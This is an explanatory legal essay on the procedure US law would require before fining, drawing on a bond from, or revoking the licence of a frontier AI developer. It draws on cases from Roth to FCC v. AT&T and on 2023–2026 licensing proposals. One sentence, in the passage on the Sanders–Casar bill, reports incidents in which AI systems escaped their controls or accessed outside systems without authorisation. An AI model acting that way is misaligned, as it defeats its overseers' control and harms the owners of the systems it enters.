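# Due process for fines, bond forfeiture and licence revocation against frontier AI developers

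## What licences, bonds and sanctions are, and where AI licensing stands

A licence is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Banks, airlines, power stations and drug manufacturers all need one. A company gets a licence by showing that it meets certain conditions, and keeps it as long as it continues to meet them. Since 2023, legislators and researchers have proposed licensing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws and bills usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power used to train their models.

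Any licensing law needs a way to deal with licensees who break the conditions. The state can take the company's money or revoke its licence. A government that began licensing AI would have to decide when it may do either and how the company may challenge it.

### The ladder of sanctions

Regulators usually start with a warning. The agency tells the licensee what is wrong and often sets a cure period, which is time to fix the breach before facing a heavier sanction. If the licensee does not fix it, the usual next step is a civil penalty, which is a fine outside the criminal law.

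In some industries, the licensee also posts a compliance bond, which is money or a guarantee lodged in advance that the state may take if the licensee breaks stated duties. The guarantee often comes from a surety, a third party (commonly an insurer) that promises to pay if the licensee defaults. Bond forfeiture means the state takes all or part of the bond. A regulator has to collect a fine from a company that may refuse to pay or may have gone bankrupt, whereas with a bond the state already holds the money or a surety's promise to pay it. The US Federal Communications Commission uses the term "forfeiture order" for its decision that a company owes a civil penalty, which doesn't involve a bond.

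The remaining sanctions limit or withdraw the licence itself. An operating restriction narrows it, so a developer might be allowed to keep serving its current customers but not to release anything new. A suspension withdraws the licence temporarily. Revocation withdraws it with no end date, and the company must reapply if it wants to return. A daily fine that runs for a year can hurt a company more than a weekend suspension, so severity does not always follow this order.

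*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much larger proposal for AI rules, has a similar ladder of sanctions. It begins with publicity (financial regulators in the US and the EU publish their decisions against named firms), moves on to fines, and reserves exclusion from the market for the worst conduct. The paper's example is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, and that ignores the regulator's explicit instructions to stop. The paper also points out that a state can exclude someone from an activity that needs no licence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies, though nobody needs its permission to become one. A government without a licensing law may therefore still be able to stop a company.

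### Procedural due process

Procedural due process is the set of steps a government must follow when it takes something from a person or company. In the United States, the duty comes from the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states. Both forbid taking life, liberty or property without "due process of law". For a company facing a sanction, this usually means notice of the accusation and the action the agency plans to take, a chance to respond with evidence and argument, a decision-maker with no stake in the result, reasons for the decision, and review by somebody else, normally a court.

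The timing of a hearing matters because a company can contest a sanction before it takes effect only if the hearing comes first. A company under emergency suspension gets its hearing afterwards. A court reviewing the sanction may ask only whether the agency's decision was reasonable, or it may hold a de novo trial, deciding the facts and the law afresh without deferring to the agency. Because review can take months, it matters a great deal whether the company can obtain a stay, an order that puts the sanction on hold during the challenge. Without a stay, a company that wins its challenge can have a fine refunded with interest, but it may not regain customers who left during a shutdown.

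### What an AI licence could cover

"A licence for AI" could mean several different permissions. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the process into assembling a computing cluster, training a model on it, and deploying the finished model to users. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would hold another to train a model there, and after training OpenAI would apply for a third to offer the model to customers. Smith also allows for simpler versions, such as a single licence for the whole process, or a deployment licence that a company can obtain only if it trained the model safely.

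A law that licensed only deployment would not cover models used inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues observe that developers test models on a small scale and use them internally well before any wide release, and that a developer might never release a model and sell only what it produces. Such a law would also fail to cover theft, because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system) can leak from a company that has never served a customer.

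The division matters for sanctions because the state can withdraw each permission alone, and each withdrawal hurts different people:

| Permission withdrawn | What stops | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | Covered work at that site | Other developers who rent machines there |
| Training | New or unfinished models | Few outsiders at first; existing products keep running |
| Internal use | The company's own work with an unreleased model | Few outsiders |
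| Deployment | Access for users | Every customer who depends on the model |

A regulator that issues separate licences for training and deployment can suspend or revoke only the one for the stage where the breach happened. If a developer guards its weights badly, stopping its next training run is relevant to the problem, while cutting off its customers may not be. With one licence for everything, the regulator can only halt both, unless the law also lets it impose restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues note a related choice between licensing the activity and licensing the company. If the licence covers the company, losing it means losing permission for all its models at once.

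### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Licensing initially had some support within the AI industry. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. That same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. The framework stated principles but did not set out the procedure.

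The paper by Anderljung and colleagues also dates from 2023. Its many contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not have to agree with all of it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They could cite fewer parallels for licensing development than for licensing deployment, but there were some, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need before anyone may test them.

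The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that December, set out full statutory text for overseeing frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that were either broadly capable or built for fields such as biology or cyber operations. A new Commerce Department office, led by an Under Secretary, would have overseen them. Developers would have had to test their models and submit the results before deployment, and the office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. The Under Secretary could have forbidden deployment of a model found to pose insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

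The bill gave the developer a fair amount of procedure at that point. The developer would receive the decision, with an explanation, within five days of the end of the review. It could ask for a second review, which the office had to finish within 90 days, and it could appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who also had 90 days. All of this took place inside one department, and the bill gave a developer that lost no express route to a court, although general US law on agency decisions might have supplied one.

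The bill gave developers much less procedural protection against fines than against the loss of a product. The Under Secretary was to fine anyone who broke the Act or its regulations up to $1 million a day, and the text provided no hearing or appeal for those fined. The bill also did not create a licence in the strict sense, because a developer that had done its testing and given notice could deploy without approval unless the Under Secretary had prohibited it. The bill contained no bond, and it lapsed without becoming law.

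### Where things stand in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a licence to train or deploy a frontier model. Existing laws, such as the EU AI Act and the frontier AI statutes of California and New York, mostly impose duties and penalise breaches.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several federal agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability in cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive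 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order contains no penalty for a developer that does not participate. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, provides that the order creates no right, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that objects to its treatment under the framework therefore cannot rely on the order itself in court.

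Critics still call this licensing. The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article based on events after the signing. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The government finished its framework in early August and, according to the Center, declined to publish it. The law firm HSF Kramer had reached a similar view in June, describing a "not-so 'voluntary'" review backed by the threat of sudden export controls.

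The Center is a progressive think tank that consistently opposes the administration, yet it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its best evidence is OpenAI's own statement, since a company that delays a launch at the government's request and goes ahead once the government agrees is behaving as a licensee would. Legally, the arrangement is still not a licence, because the order makes no release unlawful and the compulsion comes from separate export powers. The developer may be worse off than under a true licence. When an agency refuses a licence, the company can demand reasons and usually challenge the decision in court, but a request gives it much less to appeal against. The Center proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

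Congress has many drafts before it but has enacted none. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to full licensing. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models. For a violation, they could lose that authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other connected assets. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, interprets as forced dissolution. Sanders's office defends the bill by pointing to recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and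 Meta escaped their controls or entered outside systems without authorisation. Such incidents are the kind of evidence Anderljung and colleagues had asked for in 2023, but it does not follow that this bill is the right response.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is modelled on national bank charters. It is still an outline, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new authority. Every charter would come up for reapproval after ten years.

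Other drafts would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to hold a licence. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies together with a power to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would put large developers on a public register and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, but it would license only outside auditors. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rule under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such narrow conditions, since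 the rule could be used against it. The draft is still a useful comparison because it requires a court to decide before the sanction applies, whereas the 2024 bill had a department reviewing its own decision.

After the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027, while the White House stays Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

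No AI law or published bill appears to require a compliance bond. The "AI Bonds" in Jayapal's outline are payments to Americans, funded by a data tax and civil penalties. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow asset forfeiture after a violation, but the company would not have to lodge anything beforehand. The idea of a bond for AI developers therefore comes from older industries such as mining, where operators put up money against the cost of restoring the land. A regulator can estimate that cost before the digging starts, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the cost of a stolen model.

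Suppose Congress nevertheless passes a licensing law that requires a bond. A developer holds one licence to train and another to deploy, and a surety has guaranteed its bond. Under a condition of the training licence, only named employees may access the model's weights. An inspector reports that a contractor's account had access for three months, and nobody can tell whether anyone took a copy. The developer says the inspector misread the logs. Meanwhile, it is training a new model, and millions of people are using its current one. May the government take the developer's money, revoke a licence or do both, and what procedure must it follow first?

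## How US courts decide how much procedure is due

A company that claims a right to a hearing under the due process clauses must first show that the government is taking its liberty or property. Otherwise it has no constitutional right to a hearing, however much money it stands to lose. Once the company has shown this, the court decides what kind of hearing it should get, and when. The federal district court in New Hampshire described this as a two-step analysis in *Baker-Chaput v. Cammett* (1976), a case about local welfare payments.

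### Property and liberty

The leading case on the first step concerns David Roth, whom Wisconsin State University-Oshkosh hired in 1968 to teach political science for one academic year. During that year the university told him it would not rehire him, without giving a reason or offering a hearing. Roth had criticised the administration and believed this was the reason. Two lower courts sided with him on procedure because they thought his interest in the job outweighed the university's interest in acting without a hearing.

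In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that the nature of the interest determines whether due process applies at all, while weighing interests helps a court choose the form of a hearing. To have property in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", not just a desire for it or an expectation of receiving it. The claim has to come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute, a regulation or a contract. Roth's appointment ran until 30 June, and nothing in state law or the university's rules promised him another year.

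Under the Wisconsin statute, a teacher became permanent after four years, and the university could then dismiss that teacher only "for cause upon written charges". Officials had "unfettered discretion" over whether to rehire someone like Roth. The drafters of an AI licensing law would have to choose between similar wordings. If the agency may revoke a training licence only for a serious breach of its conditions, the developer has a claim to keep the licence as long as it complies, and that claim is property. If the agency "may revoke at will", the developer probably has no property in the licence and no constitutional right to a hearing when it is revoked.

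Calling a licence a "privilege" should not affect whether due process protects it, because the Court in *Roth* rejected the old rule that due process covered rights but not privileges. The Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company called Dotty's in a dispute over gambling licences in Clark County, Nevada. The judges noted that the county code called such a licence a "privilege" and gave the county "broad final discretion in all licensing matters". After *Roth*, only the discretion can justify the result. A legislature that wants to keep developers from having a property interest in their licences therefore has to give the agency real freedom to revoke them. Companies may then hesitate to spend billions of dollars relying on a licence that an official can withdraw without a reason.

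Applicants usually lose at the first step. In *Erdelyi v. O'Brien* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman applying for her first concealed-weapon permit had no property or liberty interest in getting one. A trial court took a similar view of cannabis licences, citing a long line of cases in which first-time applicants were "not even entitled to minimal due process", according to the law firm Plunkett Cooney's note *Appellate Court Confirms Denial of Marijuana License Isn't Violation*. In a junkyard dispute summarised by the case database Go Syfert, the court used a more exact test, under which an applicant has a property interest only if fair procedure would have made approval certain or very likely. The junkyard's owners failed because the zoning board had wide discretion to refuse. Existing permit holders are in a much better position. CTAS's *Hearings and Due Process*, guidance from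 the University of Tennessee, advises that the holder of a beer permit has a right to notice and a hearing, since a livelihood may depend on the permit.

An applicant can still have a claim if the law leaves the agency little choice. A footnote in *Roth* describes the case of a lawyer whom the federal Board of Tax Appeals had refused permission to practise before it. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the Board's published eligibility rules gave the lawyer an interest that called for notice and a hearing, even though the Board had some discretion. An AI statute under which the agency "shall" license any developer whose model passes certain tests would put a developer that passed them in a similar position, but a statute directing the agency to license models when it considers this to be in the public interest would not.

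Whether a licensee has a property interest in renewal also depends on the wording of the law. The applicant in *Jacobson v. Hannifin* had held casino gaming licences, but they had expired, and the court treated him like a first-time applicant. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Connecticut law gave a precious-metals dealer no property interest in renewing its licence. A lower court had awarded the dealer $352,660 in damages on that claim. An agency's past practice might occasionally help a licensee. Roth argued that his university rehired most teachers on one-year appointments, but the Supreme Court said the trial court had found no practice strong enough to count as a "common law" of re-employment. A developer whose agency had renewed every compliant licence for ten years could try the same argument with better evidence.

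Fines and bonds raise no such difficulty, because money is clearly property. A developer that deposits cash with the state normally keeps a claim to its return unless the developer commits a breach.

Liberty, the other protected interest, covers some harms even when a person has no legal claim to a benefit. The Court said Roth's case would have been different if the university had accused him of dishonesty or immorality, or had barred him from every state university. An agency that accused a developer's chief scientist of hiding test results, and banned that person from the industry, would come close to doing both. The Court also noted that officials must sometimes hold an adversary hearing before they directly restrain speech, even when it is still undecided whether the Constitution protects that speech. How far that would help a developer depends on whether a model counts as speech, which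 the courts have not settled.

### When a developer's interest begins

Besides a licence, a developer could claim a property interest in developing a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a court is unlikely to find such an interest before the model exists. But they warn that a developer might claim one earlier. By the time training starts, it has written code, designed the model's architecture and spent a great deal of money, and that spending could create an expectation of being allowed to continue. Mark and Scher have little reason to exaggerate developers' rights, since they believe that restricting the release of dangerous models is in the public interest. They advise legislators to specify the stage at which any entitlement begins, and to start certification as early as the planning of a model.

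The argument that spending money entitles a developer to due process looks weak after *Roth*. A company that spends a billion dollars preparing to train a model, when nobody has promised it a licence, has what the Court called a "unilateral expectation". It would need something in the statute or the agency's conduct that gave it reason to rely on approval. Mark and Scher mention, but do not explore, the possibility that such spending might support a compensation claim under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause.

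A developer's claim to the model itself is stronger. Mark and Scher note that a company may hold copyright in code and datasets, trade secrets in weights and perhaps patents in the architecture. These rights do not come from the licensing law, so an agency that seized a developer's weights or ordered their deletion would probably be taking property even if the company had never held a licence. The company would keep everything it already owned if the agency only refused permission for the next training run.

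Mark and Scher also recommend licences that lapse unless the company renews them in time, because a licence with no end date gives its holder an indefinite entitlement. The gaming and precious-metals cases suggest that this would work. But it would also let an agency avoid a hearing. Officials could wait for a licence to expire and decline to renew it instead of proving a breach, and the developer would lose its product without any constitutional right to an explanation. Congress could prevent this by requiring good cause for refusing renewal. The Constitution would allow that requirement, since the majority in *Roth* said expressly that it was not deciding whether a hearing or a statement of reasons would be wise.

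Mark and Scher call the due process concerns "negligible" in their summary, but they are more cautious in their fuller discussion. They say there that a court may require a hearing on a company's fault before the company loses its licence, relying on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a case about drivers' licences. That seems right for any licence the agency can revoke only for cause. They argue from the Fourteenth Amendment. A federal licence would fall under the Fifth, but courts use the same analysis for both.

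### The three factors

Once a company has shown a protected interest, the court must decide how much procedure the company is due and when. Two welfare cases from the 1970s show the range of what courts require.

Before New York City stopped welfare payments to people it judged ineligible, it gave them seven days' notice with reasons and let them send a written statement to a more senior official. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was inadequate, because a welfare recipient who waits for a later hearing may have no "means by which to live while he waits". The city had to let recipients appear in person before payments stopped, put their case orally, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they wished. An impartial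 official then had to decide on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. Even where a statute determines whether a person has property, it cannot by itself settle how much procedure is enough to take that property away.

Six years later the Court held that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him that it had tentatively found he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed the finding by letter, the agency confirmed it, and his payments stopped. He could have had an oral hearing later, but he sued, arguing that he was entitled to one before his payments stopped.

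In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell set out the three factors that American courts have used ever since:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

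Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so people who lost them were less likely to be destitute than people who lost welfare, and those who won a later hearing got full back pay. Doctors' reports usually decided whether someone still qualified, and these are easier to judge on paper than a disputed account of someone's household. Earlier hearings would also have cost money, and about 3.7 million people were receiving benefits under the programme in 1974.

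Eldridge did receive notice, reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to his file and a chance to reply before his payments stopped. So a court can refuse a company a trial-type hearing before a sanction but still require the agency to consider its written arguments. The Court also mentioned an intermediate arrangement it had approved for federal employees facing dismissal. They received the charge, time to answer it in writing and an opportunity to appear in person, with a full evidentiary hearing only after the dismissal.

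On the first factor, the developer accused of letting a contractor's account reach its weights can't claim to be in the position of a welfare recipient. The Court in *Goldberg* distinguished welfare recipients from, among others, a "blacklisted government contractor". But the reasoning against Eldridge doesn't fit the developer well either. Back pay made him whole, at least in theory, whereas restoring a suspended licence doesn't bring back lost customers. The Court also counted the length of a possible wrongful deprivation as part of the harm. Eldridge faced a wait of more than a year for a final decision, and a suspended model may be obsolete after a year.

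The second factor depends on what is in dispute. An exchange of documents may be enough to settle which files the account opened, because access logs are a little like medical reports. But somebody needs to question the contractor if the dispute is over whether the contractor made a copy and then lied about it.

The third factor works differently for AI than it did for benefits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so hearings would cost a government little, and it would have to argue instead that letting the developer keep operating was dangerous. In an emergency, that argument can justify suspending a licence before a hearing, but the hearing must then follow promptly, as the Supreme Court held for a racehorse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). Judge Rita Lin has already applied the factors to a dispute with an AI company, in Anthropic's 2026 litigation against the federal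 government.

### Taking money first

The state has a stronger case for acting before a hearing when it takes money that it can give back. In 1919 the Coombe Garment Company distributed its assets to its shareholders and dissolved, leaving $9,306.36 of tax unpaid. I. L. Phillips, who had owned a quarter of the company, received $17,139.61. The tax authorities sought the whole debt from him alone, and later from his estate. His executors objected that the authorities could collect before any court had decided he was liable.

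In *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an estate that objected to tax collection before a court had determined its liability. Justice Brandeis wrote that where only property rights were at stake, "mere postponement of the judicial enquiry" did not violate due process, provided that the later review was adequate. The estate could pay and sue for a refund, or it could petition the Board of Tax Appeals within 60 days and get a full hearing, usually before paying anything. If it then appealed to a court, it could delay payment by giving a bond.

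A government that wanted to draw on a compliance bond before any hearing would cite *Phillips*, where the Court spoke generally of "pecuniary obligations to the government", which could include a bond. But Brandeis relied on the government's need to secure its revenue promptly, and a regulator that punishes a breach is not trying to fund the state. In *Roth*, the Court also later listed *Phillips* among the "rare and extraordinary" cases in which a hearing could wait. A possible refund makes a wrongful taking less harmful, which counts under the first *Mathews* factor, but it doesn't excuse the agency from giving notice and considering a reply.

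### An illustrative calculation

The *Mathews* factors resemble a comparison of costs, and some invented figures show why money and permission can come out so differently. Suppose that a full hearing before a sanction costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a wrongful sanction from 20% to 10%. It is worth holding first if

reduction in the chance of error × loss from a wrongful sanction > cost of the hearing + expected harm from waiting.

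If an agency wrongly draws $100 million from a developer's bond and the state returns the money after a year, the developer might lose $8 million in financing costs. If the agency instead suspends the developer's deployment licence for 90 days, the developer might lose $20 million a day.

| | Bond draw | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the sanction is wrongful | $8 million | $1.8 billion |
| Expected saving from a prior hearing | $0.8 million | $180 million |
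| Cost of the hearing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net value, before any harm from waiting | −$4.2 million | +$175 million |

A full hearing before the bond is drawn costs about six times what it saves. At the same financing rate, it would save more than it costs only if the bond exceeded $625 million. A full hearing before the suspension saves more than it costs if the shutdown would last more than two and a half days.

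The suspension figure leaves out the danger of letting the developer carry on. The hearing should come before the suspension unless the expected harm from waiting for it exceeds $175 million. If the feared disaster would cost $10 billion, that threshold is a 1.75% chance that it happens during the wait and that a suspension would have prevented it. If the probability is 0.1% a day, the expected harm reaches $175 million after about 17 days, so the hearing could still come first if the wait were two weeks, but not if it were two months.

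A cheaper procedure can be worth its cost even when a full hearing isn't. Suppose a written exchange costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of error from 20% to 15%. Holding it before the bond draw would save $400,000, so the agency should let the developer reply on paper first.

Nobody could estimate the real numbers with much confidence. If one official put the chance that a given security failure leads to a $10 billion disaster within a month at 1% and another put it at 3%, they would reach opposite results. Even error rates are hard to measure. The parties in *Mathews* had records from a programme with millions of recipients, yet they proposed reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because recipients could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless.

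The sums also include only the developer's losses. Customers who built their businesses on a suspended model would also lose money, which strengthens the case for a hearing before suspension. The interests of people a disaster would hurt weigh against it, and the $10 billion may understate their potential losses. A court could consider both groups under the third factor, since Justice Powell included "other societal costs" in the public interest. Occasionally, someone other than the licence holder may also have a due process claim. CTAS reports a Tennessee attorney general's opinion on a law that blocked new beer permits for a year at premises where officials had revoked one. The attorney general thought the law might be unconstitutional if applied to a landlord who was not the permit holder.

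A smaller problem with the $5 million is that the developer might demand a full hearing afterwards anyway. Holding it earlier would then mostly change when the money is spent, which strengthens the case for a prior hearing, even for the bond.

Courts don't do this arithmetic. Justice Powell wrote that financial cost alone was not "a controlling weight" and that the decision involved more than "ad hoc weighing" of burdens. Judges look at how a procedure works across the general run of cases. The Court also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the benefits programme, and a judge reviewing an AI regulator might similarly defer to its judgment of the technical danger. But with so few licensees, there would be no general run of cases, so the judge would have to focus more on the individual developer.

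### Dignity and participation

Critics of *Mathews* object that it treats a hearing as little more than a way to avoid mistakes. In *Goldberg* the justices had written of the nation's commitment to the "dignity and wellbeing" of everyone within its borders, and of helping poor people take part in the life of the community. On that view the state owes people a chance to answer before it acts against them, even if the answer is unlikely to change the result. None of the three *Mathews* factors obviously covers this. Justice Brennan, who wrote *Goldberg*, dissented in *Mathews* on the related ground that the majority had guessed at the hardship of losing benefits. Eldridge had suffered harm that full back pay would not have undone: after his benefits stopped, his lender foreclosed on his home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

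The *Mathews* majority kept a minimum of procedure that doesn't depend on weighing costs and benefits. It described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". It also warned that, because agencies have limited budgets, paying for extra hearings might reduce benefits for people who deserved them.

The objection carries less weight for a frontier developer than it did for Eldridge. A corporation has no home to lose and no dignity of the kind the *Goldberg* justices had in mind. Its best argument for taking part is that it knows its own systems better than the regulator does, and the second factor already covers that. The objection is stronger for the contractor whose account was used to access the weights, or for an engineer whom an inspector accuses of lying about that access. If the agency names them in its decision and their careers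 depend on the finding, they have the same reason as Eldridge to want a hearing, and the company's lawyers may have no interest in requesting one for them.

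## Fines: when an agency may decide and when a jury must

Notice and a chance to reply may satisfy due process before a fine, but a federal regulator must also comply with the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury trial in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars. Where that right applies, the agency cannot make the final decision on whether a company pays, even if its own hearing was fair. The Supreme Court has set limits on what an agency may decide in two recent cases, one about a hedge fund manager and the other about mobile phone companies.

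### *Jarkesy* and the public-rights exception

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in his two hedge funds. It tried the case before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, and imposed a civil penalty of $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that this violated his Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial.

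The Court first had to decide whether the claim was "legal in nature", meaning the sort the old courts of law heard with a jury. The courts of equity sat without juries and mostly gave other remedies, such as injunctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the remedy was the most important factor. A civil penalty is meant to punish a wrongdoer, whereas an equitable remedy restores things to how they were before the wrong, so a penalty is a legal remedy. The similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed that the claim was legal.

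As an exception, Congress may let agencies decide cases involving "public rights". The Court has never fully defined these rights, but they include tax collection, immigration, foreign commerce, public benefits and patents. In *Jarkesy*, the Court warned that the exception has "no textual basis in the Constitution" and refused to extend it to a claim so much like fraud.

An AI regulator could still try to use the exception. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace-safety rules without a jury, and the majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. The safety rules were detailed technical standards with no common-law counterpart. A licence condition that model weights must stay on a particular type of hardware looks similar. But a duty to take "reasonable"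 security precautions looks more like the law of negligence, and a ban on lying to the regulator looks like fraud. The agency might therefore need a jury to enforce some licence conditions but not others. A fine for sending weights abroad without permission might come within the exception as a matter of foreign commerce, though that is also untested. Congress would be safer assuming that a jury must be available for every fine.

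### The location-data fines

Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 journalists reported security breaches in these programmes. One buyer, Securus, provided location data to police officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authority first. A Missouri sheriff reportedly got the data by uploading irrelevant documents. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that the carriers had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. This is much the same accusation as that against the developer whose contractor had access to its weights.

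According to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the FCC then sent each carrier a "notice of apparent liability", which had to identify the rules the carrier had apparently broken and the facts behind the allegation. The carriers replied in writing. The FCC reduced Verizon's penalty after considering its reply, then issued forfeiture orders for about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. The FCC sent the notices in February 2020 and imposed the fines four years later, according to The Next Web's *The Supreme Court will not help Verizon recover $47mn over location data*. The Communications Act also allows a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, but in practice the FCC doesn't use it.

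A company that receives a forfeiture order has two options. It can pay and ask a federal appeals court to review the order. That court has no jury and works from the agency's record, deferring to the agency on the facts. Or the company can do nothing, in which case section 504 of the Act lets the government recover the money only by suing in a federal district court, where the company gets a trial de novo. The Justice Department doesn't have to sue, but if it does, it must do so within five years of the date of the order.

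AT&T and Verizon paid their FCC fines and appealed, arguing that the agency had punished them without a jury. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T, reasoning that a trial afterwards came too late because the FCC had already found the facts and "levied punishment". The Second Circuit ruled against Verizon, reasoning that the order didn't compel anyone to pay. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the Second Circuit by 8 to 1.

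### Why the orders were lawful

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment requires only that a party can insist on a jury before anyone conclusively settles its legal obligations. The jury need not sit at any particular stage of the dispute. In *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), the Court allowed a federal commission to order railways to compensate overcharged customers, because a customer could enforce the order only by winning a jury trial. The jury in that case could treat the commission's report as initial evidence, and the FCC's findings carry less weight still.

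The Supreme Court relied on several features of the Communications Act to show that a forfeiture order settles nothing:

- The FCC cannot seize a company's assets or put a lien on its property to collect the money.
- The company owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying.
- Under section 504(c), the FCC cannot use an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment.
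- At trial the government has to prove its case from the beginning, as though the FCC had never found any facts.

The SEC had much stronger powers over Jarkesy. It could have collected its penalty by garnishing his wages or deducting it from his tax refund, and if it had gone to court to enforce the order, no jury would have reconsidered whether he had broken the law.

The trial covers law as well as fact. Several lower courts had limited section 504 trials to the facts, so a company had to accept the FCC's interpretation of its own rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* notes that the Court has now rejected that approach. This would matter a great deal in AI, where the first disputes would probably be about what new terms such as "adequate security" mean. The jury might not set the fine, however. In *Tull v.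 United States* (1987), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable but that a judge may set the penalty.

The carriers also argued that the scheme coerced them into giving up their right to a jury. If they paid, they were guaranteed judicial review, but only deferential review. If they refused, they remained under a finding that they had broken the law while they waited for a trial that might never come. Meanwhile, the FCC, which regulates most of their business, might hold the refusal against them.

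Roberts answered that the right to a jury applies only in "suits", so it does not arise unless the government sues, and that the supposed pressure was too slight to matter anyway. Section 504(c) bars the FCC from holding an unpaid order against a company, and damage to reputation is a milder threat than the longer prison sentence a criminal defendant may risk by refusing to plead guilty. The FCC may still consider the underlying facts in a later proceeding, but the company can contest them afresh there.

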